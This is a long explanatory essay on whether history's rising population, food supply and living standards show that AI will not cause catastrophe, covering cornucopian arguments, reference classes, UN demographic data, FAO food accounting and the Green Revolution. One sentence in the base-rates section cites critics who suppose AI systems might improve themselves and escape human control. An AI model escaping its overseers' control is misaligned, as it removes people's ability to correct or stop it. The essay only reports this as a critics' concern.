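# Whether past growth in population and material abundance shows that technological change will not cause catastrophe

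## The argument from past abundance and the terms it uses

The world's population grew from about 2 billion in the late 1920s to about 7.8 billion in 2020. Over the same period, the supply of food per person rose, as did the supply of most other goods. Many writers treat this history as a reason to trust technological change in general, and they now apply the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that people also feared earlier machines, and those machines made life better.

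The argument comes from cornucopianism, the view that advances in technology can go on meeting humanity's material needs more or less without limit. Its best-known modern defender was the economist Julian Simon, who argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people find a way around almost any shortage. Simon was writing about resources, but people now also use the argument to answer warnings that AI could kill everyone, so it has to support a broader claim.

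People tend to conflate the claim that technology has raised average welfare with the claim that it will not cause a disaster too large to recover from. Some writers accept the first claim and reject the second without contradiction.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. World population roughly quadrupled in a century.
2. Food and goods per person rose as well.
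3. Technology was the main cause.
4. AI is another general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity and computing.
5. A new general-purpose technology will probably affect people much as the earlier ones did.
6. So AI will probably bring abundance and not catastrophe.

Hardly anyone states the fifth step, but the conclusion depends on it because the first four steps only describe the past or classify AI.

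The argument needs both population growth and rising supply per person, because a larger population alone does not show that people live better. For most of history humanity lived in a Malthusian trap, in which extra output led to more people rather than more output per person, so living standards stayed near subsistence. If a village of 100 people doubled its harvest, it would grow until 200 people shared the food, each eating as much as the first hundred had. *The world population grew fast over the last 60 years*, from Our World in Data, dates the escape from this pattern to recent decades. Calories have since grown faster than population on every continent, according to figures reprinted in *On every continent, food supplies have grown faster than the population*, from Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of rising living standards. Human Progress also multiplies the two increases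 into a single figure for "global food abundance", which counts extra people as a gain as well as extra food.

The causal step is imprecise because "technology" covers more than inventions. Canals, railways, motorways and the internet all relied in part on government support, and public spending on science and health lay behind much of the rise in life expectancy. If institutions helped produce past abundance, projecting the trend forward also assumes that they will keep pace with AI. Economists do not take continued progress for granted either. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, subtitled his Nobel lecture "Can Progress Be Sustained?" Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) discusses the lecture.

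The term general-purpose technology comes from economics. It means a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set three criteria:

- **Pervasiveness.** Many other sectors use the technology as an input.
- **Potential for technical improvement.** The technology has room to keep getting better.
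- **Innovational complementarities.** Progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all of the criteria. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) agrees, and adds that AI reaches deeper into cognitive and professional work than earlier waves of technology did. But the label does not show how large the benefits will be. Jovanovic and Rousseau used these criteria to compare electrification with information technology and judged the two eras similar, whereas the economist Robert Gordon had argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity.

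The criteria for a general-purpose technology concern reach and productivity, not safety. Under the complementarity criterion, a technology that speeds up research in every sector also speeds up weapons research. So even if AI is a general-purpose technology, that is very little evidence about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

### Who makes the argument

Several recent versions of the argument come from commentators at free-market think tanks. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but recommends history as "a helpful guide". The title continues, "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute makes the case at greater length in *AI*. He borrows a question from the nineteenth-century historian Thomas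 Babington Macaulay, who asked why people "with nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only deterioration ahead. Pethokoukis writes that each wave of technology unsettled societies and caused moral panics, but also expanded prosperity, longevity and opportunity. Macaulay's question is a good challenge to someone who expects general decline, but it has less force against someone who expects improvement to continue until a sudden break.

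Newspaper columnists use the argument too. Swaminathan Aiyar's column for The Economic Times, *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), answers experts' warnings of extinction by listing past fears about resource scarcity, nuclear winter and genetic engineering that came to nothing. Aiyar also cites the bet Simon won against the biologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would get cheaper. He accepts that AI brings new problems, such as disinformation and misuse, but expects human ingenuity to keep them in check.

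The items on Aiyar's list are not equally good evidence. The scarcity forecasts were tested and failed, because population and consumption grew and the shortages did not come. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war. No such war has taken place, so the absence of a nuclear winter is not evidence for or against the prediction.

Versions of the argument also appear in the technology industry and its press. The venture capitalist Vijay Pande called AI "the industrial revolution of our times" in *A.I. fear-mongering won’t make the world a better place* (2023), and another investor, Marc Andreessen, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued similarly. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column in the Irish trade press, Kitson (2026) recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon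 take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker is a prominent defender of the optimistic reading, and the blogger Scott Alexander is one of its critics.

### Four conclusions

These writers do not all draw the same conclusion. The argument gets used for at least four, which differ greatly in what they rule out:

1. Average gains from AI are likely.
2. Fears of running out of resources are overrated.
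3. No global catastrophe will occur.
4. No existential catastrophe will occur.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. With a population of over 8 billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Some events would be both, but not all. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if setting it up killed few people.

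Pethokoukis argues mainly for average gains. By the essay's figures, broad adoption of AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to American growth, which would compound into a large gain over decades. Pethokoukis is much more guarded about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and concedes that it would be "a discontinuity unlike any seen before". He claims only that AI will probably not be different in kind "anytime soon". The reassurance therefore depends on when AI might become different in kind, and Pethokoukis admits that "nobody really knows" when that would be.

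Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies the history of industry, also stops short of concluding that technological change will not cause catastrophe. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Landau-Taylor argues that the public has embraced one prediction of technological doomsday after another since the First World War, usually losing interest in each after twenty or thirty years. Yet Landau-Taylor accepts that the destructive power of technology grows over time and that industrial technology may destroy civilisation at some point. Landau-Taylor thinks the failed prophecies justify demanding complete arguments and judging each new warning on its technical merits.

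Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) argues that progress inevitably produces technologies with huge benefits and high extinction risks, and that humanity should take the benefits anyway. Whether or not that advice is good, the position is coherent, and it could not be if average gains implied safety.

Suppose a technology makes everyone 3 percent richer each year but also carries a 1-in-200 yearly chance of ending civilisation for good. The chance of surviving fifty years is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78 percent. If civilisation survives, people in year fifty will look back on unbroken growth and have incomes more than four times as high as at the start. They will probably be richer still after another fifty years, but there is a 39 percent chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred. The income figures up to year fifty would be the same if the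 yearly risk were zero.

The resource evidence does not close this gap, even though Simon offered a mechanism as well as a track record. When something runs short, its price rises, and people can make money by finding more of it or a substitute. That process works only if the warning arrives early and the harm grows slowly enough for people to respond. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* proposes a similar mechanism for AI, in which engineers make technology safe as they build it because otherwise nobody would use it. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a car that stalls or a chatbot that gives bad advice. It is less plausible where the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and least plausible where the first serious failure leaves no chance to redesign anything.

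### Base rates and the choice of comparison

The fifth step of the argument relies on forecasting from similar cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable, and a base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in that set. Much of the disagreement over AI and history is about which reference class to choose.

One possible reference class is general-purpose technologies, of which *AI and the Economy* gives five examples: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. None of them destroyed civilisation, so the base rate is zero out of five, but five is a very small sample. Even if each such technology had a one in ten chance of destroying civilisation, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five did.

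Other writers count warnings instead of technologies. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron compares current fears with older predictions and finds that forecasters consistently overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation. Miron allows that this time could be different, but would bet against it. Two of Miron's examples fit this pattern: the 1946 warning from Einstein's committee that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and the 1960s panic over automation. The other four forecasters underestimated how far a new technology would go, and none of them predicted a catastrophe. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll dismissed online commerce, Paul Krugman compared the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's, and Steve Ballmer wrote off the iPhone. Their mistakes are an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to play down AI.

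Looking at a narrower class of forecasts can reverse the conclusion. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) considers only forecasts about AI over the past decade and concludes that the people who sounded absurd were repeatedly right, while the sceptics who called AI a hoax or a bubble were repeatedly wrong. This is a serious point about who understands the pace of progress, but it is less decisive about catastrophe, because people who correctly forecast what AI would be able to do could still be wrong about what it will do to people.

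Most critics of the argument accept that population and living standards rose and that technology contributed much to this. But they deny that AI is like steam and electricity in the relevant respect, because AI systems might improve themselves in feedback loops and escape human control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this possibility with the view of AI as one more manageable technology. Critics also deny that a long record of average gains is strong evidence about the risk of a rare, irreversible disaster.

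The best-known image for this second denial comes from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and Bostrom agrees that their total effect has been overwhelmingly positive. But the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a long run of white balls does not prove that the urn has no black ones. Zimet (2026) discusses the paper from the optimists' side in *The AI Debate*.

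Zimet answers with the physicist David Deutsch's argument that every white ball taken out reduces the number of black balls left, because knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. Humans, unlike the dinosaurs, have begun to build a defence against asteroids. On this view, halting research carries its own risk of extinction. Zimet accepts that new knowledge will always bring some chance of mass destruction, but thinks stopping is more dangerous. Deutsch's argument is stronger than simply citing past successes, since it gives a reason why they might make later ones safer. How far it holds depends on the invention. A vaccine removes a danger, while a cheaper way to make viruses in a laboratory helps both vaccine designers and would-be attackers, and we cannot tell from the growth of population and food supply which of them it will help more.

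## Population and living standards in the long-run statistics

The argument from past abundance begins with the claims that population roughly quadrupled in a century and that people became better off as it grew. Both claims are correct, but the second is much better evidence than the first.

The standard source on population is *World Population Prospects*, a set of estimates and projections that UN demographers revise every two years or so. The UN has traditionally given these dates for each billion:

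| World population | Year | Years since the previous billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 1804 | |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 123 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 33 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 14 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 13 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 12 |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 12 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 11 |

The UN's estimate for today is about 8.3 billion, according to the Austrian newspaper Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

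Between 1927 and 2020 the population rose from 2 billion to 7.8 billion, a factor of 3.9. The average growth rate was ln(3.9)/93 = 0.0146, or about 1.5 percent a year, which doubles a population every 47 years. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year, fast enough to double the population in about 33 years, and has since fallen below 1 percent. The shrinking gaps in the table obscure this slowdown because each new billion is a smaller fraction of the total. Going from 2 billion to 3 billion required growth of 50 percent, while going from 7 billion to 8 billion required only 14 percent.

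Population figures for years before 1950, when the UN's country-by-country estimates start, are rough. Historians work from tax rolls, parish registers, partial censuses and guesses about how many people the farmland could feed. The US Census Bureau's compilation of published estimates runs from about 0.8 to 1.1 billion for 1800, so the date of the first billion could be wrong by decades. The 1927 date could be off by several years, since China did not hold a modern census until 1953. The UN also revises its recent figures. The 7.8 billion for 2020 comes from its 2019 revision, and the 2024 revision puts it closer to 7.9 billion. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over 100 million people, last held a census in 1984. But these errors are far too small to cast doubt on the fourfold rise.

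### Why the population grew

Demographers explain the rise by the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths fall first and births follow decades later, and the population grows quickly in between. With round numbers, it goes like this:

1. Births and deaths are both high. If a country has 40 births and 39 deaths a year for every thousand people, it grows by 0.1 percent a year.
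2. Deaths fall as food supplies become more reliable, water gets cleaner and vaccines spread. If deaths drop to 18 per thousand while births stay at 40, the country grows by 2.2 percent a year.
3. Births fall too. Parents see more of their children survive, women spend longer in school and in paid work, and contraception becomes easier to get.
4. Births and deaths are both low. Growth stops, or turns into decline if births drop below deaths.

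In the first countries to industrialise, the wealthier classes led the fall in births, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anticipated demographic collapse scatters development maps* recounts. Schooling also contributes to the fall, partly because it makes each child more expensive. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has modelled how parents choose between having more children and paying for more education for each. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming* describes the strong link he found between rising education and falling fertility.

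The timing shows that lower mortality caused most of the population growth. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* reports that births per woman fell from over five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023. The population still more than doubled over the same period. When a woman has five children and three of them die before they can become parents, the remaining two replace her and her partner. If only one dies, the next generation is twice as large, without anyone having more children.

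Population growth also continues for decades after families get smaller. The demographer Frank Swiaczny told Kurier that the large generations born earlier are now reaching childbearing age, so births stay high even though each woman has fewer children. People are also living longer.

Population grew largely because fewer children died, so its growth reflects a real improvement. But the child mortality rate measures that improvement directly.

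### Health, poverty and income

Four long series cover most of what people mean when they say that life has improved:

| Measure | Early 19th century | 1950 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age five | about 43% (1800) | over 20% | under 4% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | about 46 years | about 73 years (2023) |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | about 84% (1820) | about 55% | about 10% (2025) |
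| Output per person, in 2011 dollars | about 1,100 (1820) | about 3,400 | about 16,000 (2022) |

Child mortality is the most reliable of the four statistics. A death is easy to define, and household surveyors in most poor countries now ask women about their children's births and deaths. The recent figures come from the UN. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that assembles historical statistics, extrapolated the figure for 1800 from the few countries that kept good records.

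The life expectancy series combines the historian James Riley's estimates with the UN's. Deaths in infancy pulled the average down, so a life expectancy of 29 did not mean that adults died at 29, as people often assume. Much of the rise in life expectancy comes from the fall in child mortality, so the two statistics partly measure the same improvement.

The poverty series is the weakest. The World Bank's survey-based estimates go back only to 1981. For earlier years, the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson worked out how households might have divided estimated national income. That method is unreliable for people who grew their own food or gathered it from common land. Critics such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel argue that it overstates progress, because people who lost their land to colonisers or enclosure could earn more money and still be worse off. The current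 poverty line is also very low, at $3 a day in 2021 prices.

Estimates of output per person come from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The early estimates rest on good evidence for parts of western Europe and very little for most of Africa. Comparing incomes across two centuries also means putting a price on things that did not exist at the start. Nobody could buy an antibiotic in 1820, so the series probably understates the gain in living standards, but it also leaves out pollution and the depletion of natural resources.

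Population growth complicates the poverty figures. The 84 percent of humanity in extreme poverty in 1820 was about 880 million people, and the World Bank counts roughly 800 million now. The two figures use slightly different poverty lines, but the number of very poor people has evidently changed little in two hundred years, while the number of people who are not very poor has grown from under 200 million to more than 7 billion.

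### Why income per person is the stronger fact

In a Malthusian trap, population grows when output does, so we would see a growing population whether or not technology was improving the average person's life.

Population growth can be a misleading measure of success, as it was for the potato in Ireland before the famine. The potato feeds far more people per acre than grain does, and Ireland's population roughly doubled in the sixty years before the 1841 census, which counted over 8 million people. Many of them were extremely poor and ate little but potatoes. Blight struck the crop in 1845, and over the next few years about a million people died and at least another million emigrated.

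Income per person cannot rise for long in a Malthusian economy, so a sustained rise is much better evidence that something changed than population growth is. Since 1820 the world's population has grown about 8 times and output per person about 15 times, so total output has grown more than a hundredfold. If all of that growth had gone into supporting more people, over 100 billion people would now be living at the standard of 1820.

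Global population and living standards can also show a smooth rise on a long-run chart even when whole countries have suffered catastrophe. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, about 3 percent of humanity, yet the world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1940. The covid-19 pandemic is easier to see in the statistics because it cut global life expectancy by well over a year between 2019 and 2021, but life expectancy had recovered by 2023.

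### The slowdown

In its 2024 revision, the UN projected that the world's population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion and then fall slowly. Kurier still reported this as the UN's current forecast in July 2026. The UN put the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the population to peak much sooner. They argue that humanity has probably already dropped below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. Replacement is about 2.1 in countries where few children die, and slightly higher elsewhere. If they are right, this is the first time that has happened, even counting wars and pandemics. They project that the population will peak in 2056 at about 9 billion, according to a Chinese news report on the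 paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, notes that this is three decades earlier than the UN's date.

The paper's model covers 236 countries and territories since 1950 and splits each one's fertility into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a national trend. The national trends now drive the decline. Of these, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. The steepest recent falls are in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and education. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that people have fewer children because they get richer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, though they call this a conjecture.

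Part of the disagreement with the UN is about current fertility, because many countries count births poorly and a small error matters when fertility is so close to replacement. The rest is about whether very low birth rates will recover. The UN assumes a modest recovery in the countries where fertility is lowest, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect little more than a small rebound as women who postponed having children go on to have them.

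Other forecasts range from below the UN's to above it. A study in *The Lancet* projected a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064, with a range from 8.84 to 10.9 billion, as quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026). The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people by 2060, according to *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026), an article on the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. A peak of 9 billion is therefore at the low end. But the forecasters agree that growth will be slower than in the twentieth century, and most expect it to end this century.

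Growth in living standards has slowed too. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines health, education and income into a Human Development Index, which runs from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* finds that the index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before the pandemic. Apart from the pandemic itself, this is the slowest progress since the index began in 1990. UNDP's press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, adds that every developing region is below its pre-2020 path. The number of people in multidimensional poverty, which is measured by deprivation in areas such as nutrition, schooling and sanitation rather than by income, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. UNDP blames conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate for weakening countries' ability to recover.

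This slow year matters more because it is not the first. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025) had already projected the smallest rise since 1990 outside the crisis years. The shortfall is about two and a half times as large in the least developed countries as in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so the slowdown is not simply due to countries running out of room to improve.

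UNDP's most striking projection is that, at the current pace, the world will reach the "very high" level of human development around 2060 instead of around 2030. This deserves more caution, because nearly all of the delay comes from the assumed pace. A gap of 0.035 on the Human Development Index closes in 7 years at 0.005 a year and in 35 years at 0.001. The later date assumes that slow progress will last for decades, just as the earlier one assumed that faster progress would continue.

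### Extending the trends

The history of population statistics includes a spectacular example of a trend that fitted the past and then failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that a simple formula matched estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

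Here N is the population and t is the year. Under this formula a larger population grows faster, and the population becomes infinite on the date in the title. For 2020 it gives more than 26 billion people, over three times the real number. Assuming a constant growth rate also gives too high a figure. If the population had kept growing from 1960 at 2.1 percent a year, roughly the rate of the late 1960s, it would now be nearly 12 billion.

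Von Foerster's doomsday prediction failed because it extended a long and consistent record of population growth into a period when the causes of that growth had changed. People began to have far fewer children, and nothing in two thousand years of population figures indicated that they would. Optimists can fairly count the prediction as one more false alarm, but anyone who infers future abundance from past abundance risks the same mistake.

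The end of population growth removes one of the argument's two trends, but not necessarily the other, since income per person can keep rising in a country whose population is shrinking. It is less clear that income per person can keep rising if the whole world's population shrinks, because fewer people means fewer researchers. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that in standard models of growth driven by new ideas, living standards stagnate as the population dwindles.

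A falling population would not itself be a catastrophe in the sense used here, since it comes from people having fewer children and nobody has to die early. It could also be very gradual. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, describes its projections to 2300 in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). In the central scenario, the population peaks around 2080, falls 2.4 percent by 2100, and then falls another 58 percent over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. Small differences in fertility have large effects over such a long period, and the scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

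Spears, Vyas and colleagues calculate that if fertility never recovers, the world's population will have been above 2 billion for about 400 years in total, and four-fifths of all human births have already happened. Geruso and Spears (2023) worry that a small enough population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. On that view, the past century's growth made humanity safer in one respect, by increasing the number of people who could survive a disaster, but present birth rates would gradually remove that protection.

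## Food production compared with human needs

Food is the part of the record that best supports Simon. A 1946 survey by the UN's new Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that about two-thirds of humanity lived in areas with an inadequate food supply. In *Let us be better together* (2025), FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, recalled that survey and wrote that the world now "produces more than enough calories to feed everyone", even though its population has more than tripled. His predecessor, José Graziano da Silva, made the same point at a Paris conference in February 2015, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. He added that at least 805 million people still regularly went without enough food.

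Qu compares the two-thirds figure from 1946 with the latest figure of 8.2 percent undernourished, but the two measure different things. The 1946 figure counts everyone in areas where the average food supply was too low, including those who ate well, while the latest figure estimates how many individuals eat too little. In a speech for the same World Food Day, Qu gave the starting figure as 80 percent. Hunger has clearly become much rarer, but nobody knows exactly how much rarer.

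### How FAO counts food

FAO's claim rests on food balance sheets, which are accounts of where each country's food comes from and where it goes. FAO's *Food balance sheets and supply utilization accounts resource handbook 2025* (2025) sets out the method. For each product, in each country and year, FAO's statisticians do the following:

1. They add imports to production, then add any food that came out of storage or subtract any that went in.
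2. They subtract exports.
3. They subtract animal feed, seed, industrial uses such as biofuel, food eaten by tourists, and losses in storage and transport.
4. They treat what remains as food for the country's residents, convert it to calories, add up all the products, and divide by the population and the number of days in the year.

In short:

food = production + imports − additions to stocks − exports − feed − seed − losses − other uses

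The dietary energy supply is the number of calories available per person per day. Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so they don't affect the global figure. Farmers grew about 1,050 grams of cereals per person per day in 2022, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024*. Based on the shares in FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, people eat about 45 percent of the cereal supply directly, or roughly 470 grams, and animals eat 35 percent, or roughly 370 grams. Most of the rest goes to industry, seed and losses. The cereals people eat directly supply about 1,280 kcal per person per day.

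The world's dietary energy supply from all foods reached 3,016 kcal per person per day in 2023, the first year above 3,000. It was 2,825 in 2010 and about 2,330 in the late 1960s, according to Global Agriculture's *Availability of calories*. FAO changed its method in 2010, so the 1960s figure is not strictly comparable.

How much people need depends on their age, sex, size and activity. The UK Government uses the British guidelines of 2,500 kcal for men and 2,000 for women, which average 2,250. That is probably a little high for a whole population, because young children need less. With this benchmark the surplus is:

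3,016 − 2,250 = 766 kcal per person per day, or 34 percent

About 8.1 billion people were alive in 2023, so the same supply, shared equally and with nothing wasted, would have fed nearly 11 billion.

The data contain sizeable errors, but the surplus is large enough that they would not eliminate it. For many countries and products, nobody measures most of the quantities in the equation, so FAO estimates them with models. One model estimates the food people had in a given year from the previous year's food and the growth in population and income per person. So where a country reports little, some of the recorded rise in food supply comes from the assumption that people obtain more food as they get richer.

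### What the average hides

The balance sheets measure food that reaches shops, so the total available includes food that shops throw away and food that rots in refrigerators. The UK Government cites an estimate that shops, restaurants and households waste 19 percent of the world's food. Subtracting 19 percent from 3,016 kcal leaves 2,443 kcal and reduces the surplus from 34 percent to about 9 percent. This correction is rough because the estimate is by weight and includes peel and bones.

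Springmann (2025) used data on people's height, weight and physical activity to estimate how much they eat, and compared that with what they would need to keep a healthy weight (*Estimates of energy intake, requirements and imbalances based on anthropometric measurements*). The average requirement in 2020 was roughly 2,100 kcal a day, and people ate only about 80 kcal more than that. If both Springmann and FAO are right, most of the surplus is food that nobody eats.

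Farmers grow far more than the 3,016 kcal suggests, because some of what they grow feeds animals. The 370 grams of feed grain would provide about 1,000 kcal a day if it had the same calories per gram as the cereals people eat. Meat, eggs and milk supply about 500 kcal, and part of that comes from grass and other feed. Biofuel also used 3.4 percent of the world's maize in 2000 and 15.7 percent in 2023. In a severe shortage, people could eat much of the grain now used for feed and fuel, but farmers and governments would have to redirect it in time, and someone would have to pay for the people who could not afford it.

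Calorie supply is also a poor measure of whether a diet is healthy. The average person's supply rose by nearly 200 kcal between 2010 and 2023, of which vegetable oils and oil crops provided 64, livestock products 61, and fruit and vegetables 31. A diet that meets nutritional as well as energy needs cost an average of $4.28 a day in 2025, adjusted for local prices, up from $2.94 in 2017. WHO (2026) reports that 2.69 billion people could not afford it, which is nearly a third of humanity but fewer than in 2021. Starchy staples provide half the calories in such a diet for about a sixth of the cost, so a poor family can fill up on rice or maize and still lack iron and vitamins. Anaemia among women aged 15 to 49 rose from 27.6 percent in 2012 to 30.7 percent in 2023, and adult obesity rose from 12.1 percent in 2012 to 16.2 percent in 2024.

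The global average also combines very different regions. These are FAO's figures for 2023:

| Region | Supply per person per day | Share of calories from animal products | Share of cereals eaten directly by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,556 kcal | 7% | 69% |
| Asia | 2,991 kcal | 16% | 56% |
| Oceania | 3,137 kcal | 25% | 25% |
| Americas | 3,438 kcal | 25% | 21% |
| Europe | 3,490 kcal | 30% | 24% |

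Asia's food supply rose by almost 300 kcal per person per day between 2010 and 2023, while Africa's barely changed. Africa's average is still above the 2,250 kcal benchmark, but if Africans wasted the same 19 percent as the rest of the world, they would be left with about 2,070 kcal. Africa also has the least animal feed to fall back on, because people there already eat most of the grain.

### How farmers raised output

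Cereal production per person rose by a third between 1961 and 2022, while the population grew 2.6 times, so total production rose about 3.5 times. Cereal land grew by only about 15 percent, so almost all of the growth in production came from higher yields, which depended on nitrogen fertiliser, new crop varieties and irrigation.

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs that plants cannot break apart. Farmers used to rely on manure, on beans and clover (whose roots host bacteria that can split the pairs), and on imported guano and Chilean nitrate. The chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that these sources would not keep up with the demand for wheat. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air could be made to react with hydrogen:

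N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The product is ammonia, the starting material for nearly all nitrogen fertiliser. The reaction needs an iron catalyst, a temperature of 400 to 500°C and well over a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, built equipment that could withstand the heat and pressure, and the first factory opened in 1913. Most producers now get the hydrogen from natural gas.

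*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that fertiliser from the Haber-Bosch process was feeding 48 percent of the world's population. These estimates depend on how people might have adapted without the fertiliser, for instance by eating less meat or planting more beans, but no plausible adjustment makes its contribution small.

The development of the Haber-Bosch process fits Simon's account well, because people saw a shortage coming, looked for a substitute and found one. The process was also dangerous from the start. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914, Haber-Bosch ammonia went into explosives and helped Germany keep fighting for four years. Dependence on the process is also a risk, because today's population could not feed itself on today's diet if ammonia production stopped for long.

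Fertiliser alone could not have raised yields so far. Traditional wheat grows tall, and heavily fertilised plants produce so much grain that they topple over. In the 1950s the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, crossed local wheat with a short Japanese variety. The new plants stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short rice with the same advantages. The new varieties needed reliable water to do well, so farmers and governments dug wells and canals, and the world's irrigated area has roughly doubled since 1961. The spread of these varieties, along with fertiliser and irrigation, through Asia and Latin America is called the Green Revolution. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, while Ehrlich was predicting mass famine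 there.

Countries that adopted the new seeds were changing in other ways too, so rising harvests do not prove that the seeds made people better off. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) separates the effects by comparing how countries' yields, incomes and populations changed as high-yielding varieties of their own crops became available. Plant breeders released such varieties of wheat and rice in the 1960s, but of some other crops not until the 1980s. A country that already grew a lot of wheat could therefore benefit earlier than one that relied on cassava, for reasons that had little to do with its government or economy.

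Gollin and colleagues found that the Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised yields of food crops in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They estimated that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and there would have been 223 million more people. Better harvests reduced deaths but reduced births by more, which contradicts the simple Malthusian view that more food means more people.

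The study is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two rising trends. It would overstate the effect if the countries that produced wheat and rice in 1960 were about to grow faster anyway, which is a reasonable worry because many of them were in Asia. It also concerns a technology that governments and charities paid for and gave away, so it does not show that a new technology will have similar effects when its owners have other aims.

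Progress in farming has slowed. Economists measure it by total factor productivity, the output that farmers get from a given combination of land, labour, machinery and materials. The UK Government reports that this productivity grew by 1.68 percent a year from 2003 to 2012 and by 0.68 percent a year from 2013 to 2022.

### Hunger alongside the surplus

About 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of the world's population, were undernourished in 2025, according to *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, a report by UNICEF and four other UN agencies. That was 43 million fewer than in 2022. About 2.1 billion people were moderately or severely food insecure, meaning they sometimes had to eat less or worse food than they needed. Africa now has more hungry people (309 million) than Asia (292 million), even though its population is less than a third of Asia's.

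These figures are imprecise. Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that 608 to 696 million people faced hunger in 2025. The agencies also revise their estimates for past years. In 2024 they reported that 733 million people were undernourished in 2023, but the latest edition puts the peak at about 688 million, in 2022. The estimate for 2023 has therefore fallen by at least about 45 million, which is more than the estimated decline in hunger since the peak.

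FAO estimates undernourishment in a country by estimating how calories are distributed across the population, then calculating the share of people who get less than the minimum they need. The result depends on both the average calorie intake and how unequal intake is. FAO measures this inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of people's calorie intake divided by the mean. In Brazil, the coefficient fell from 0.31 in 1990 to 0.23 in 2014, according to Our World in Data.

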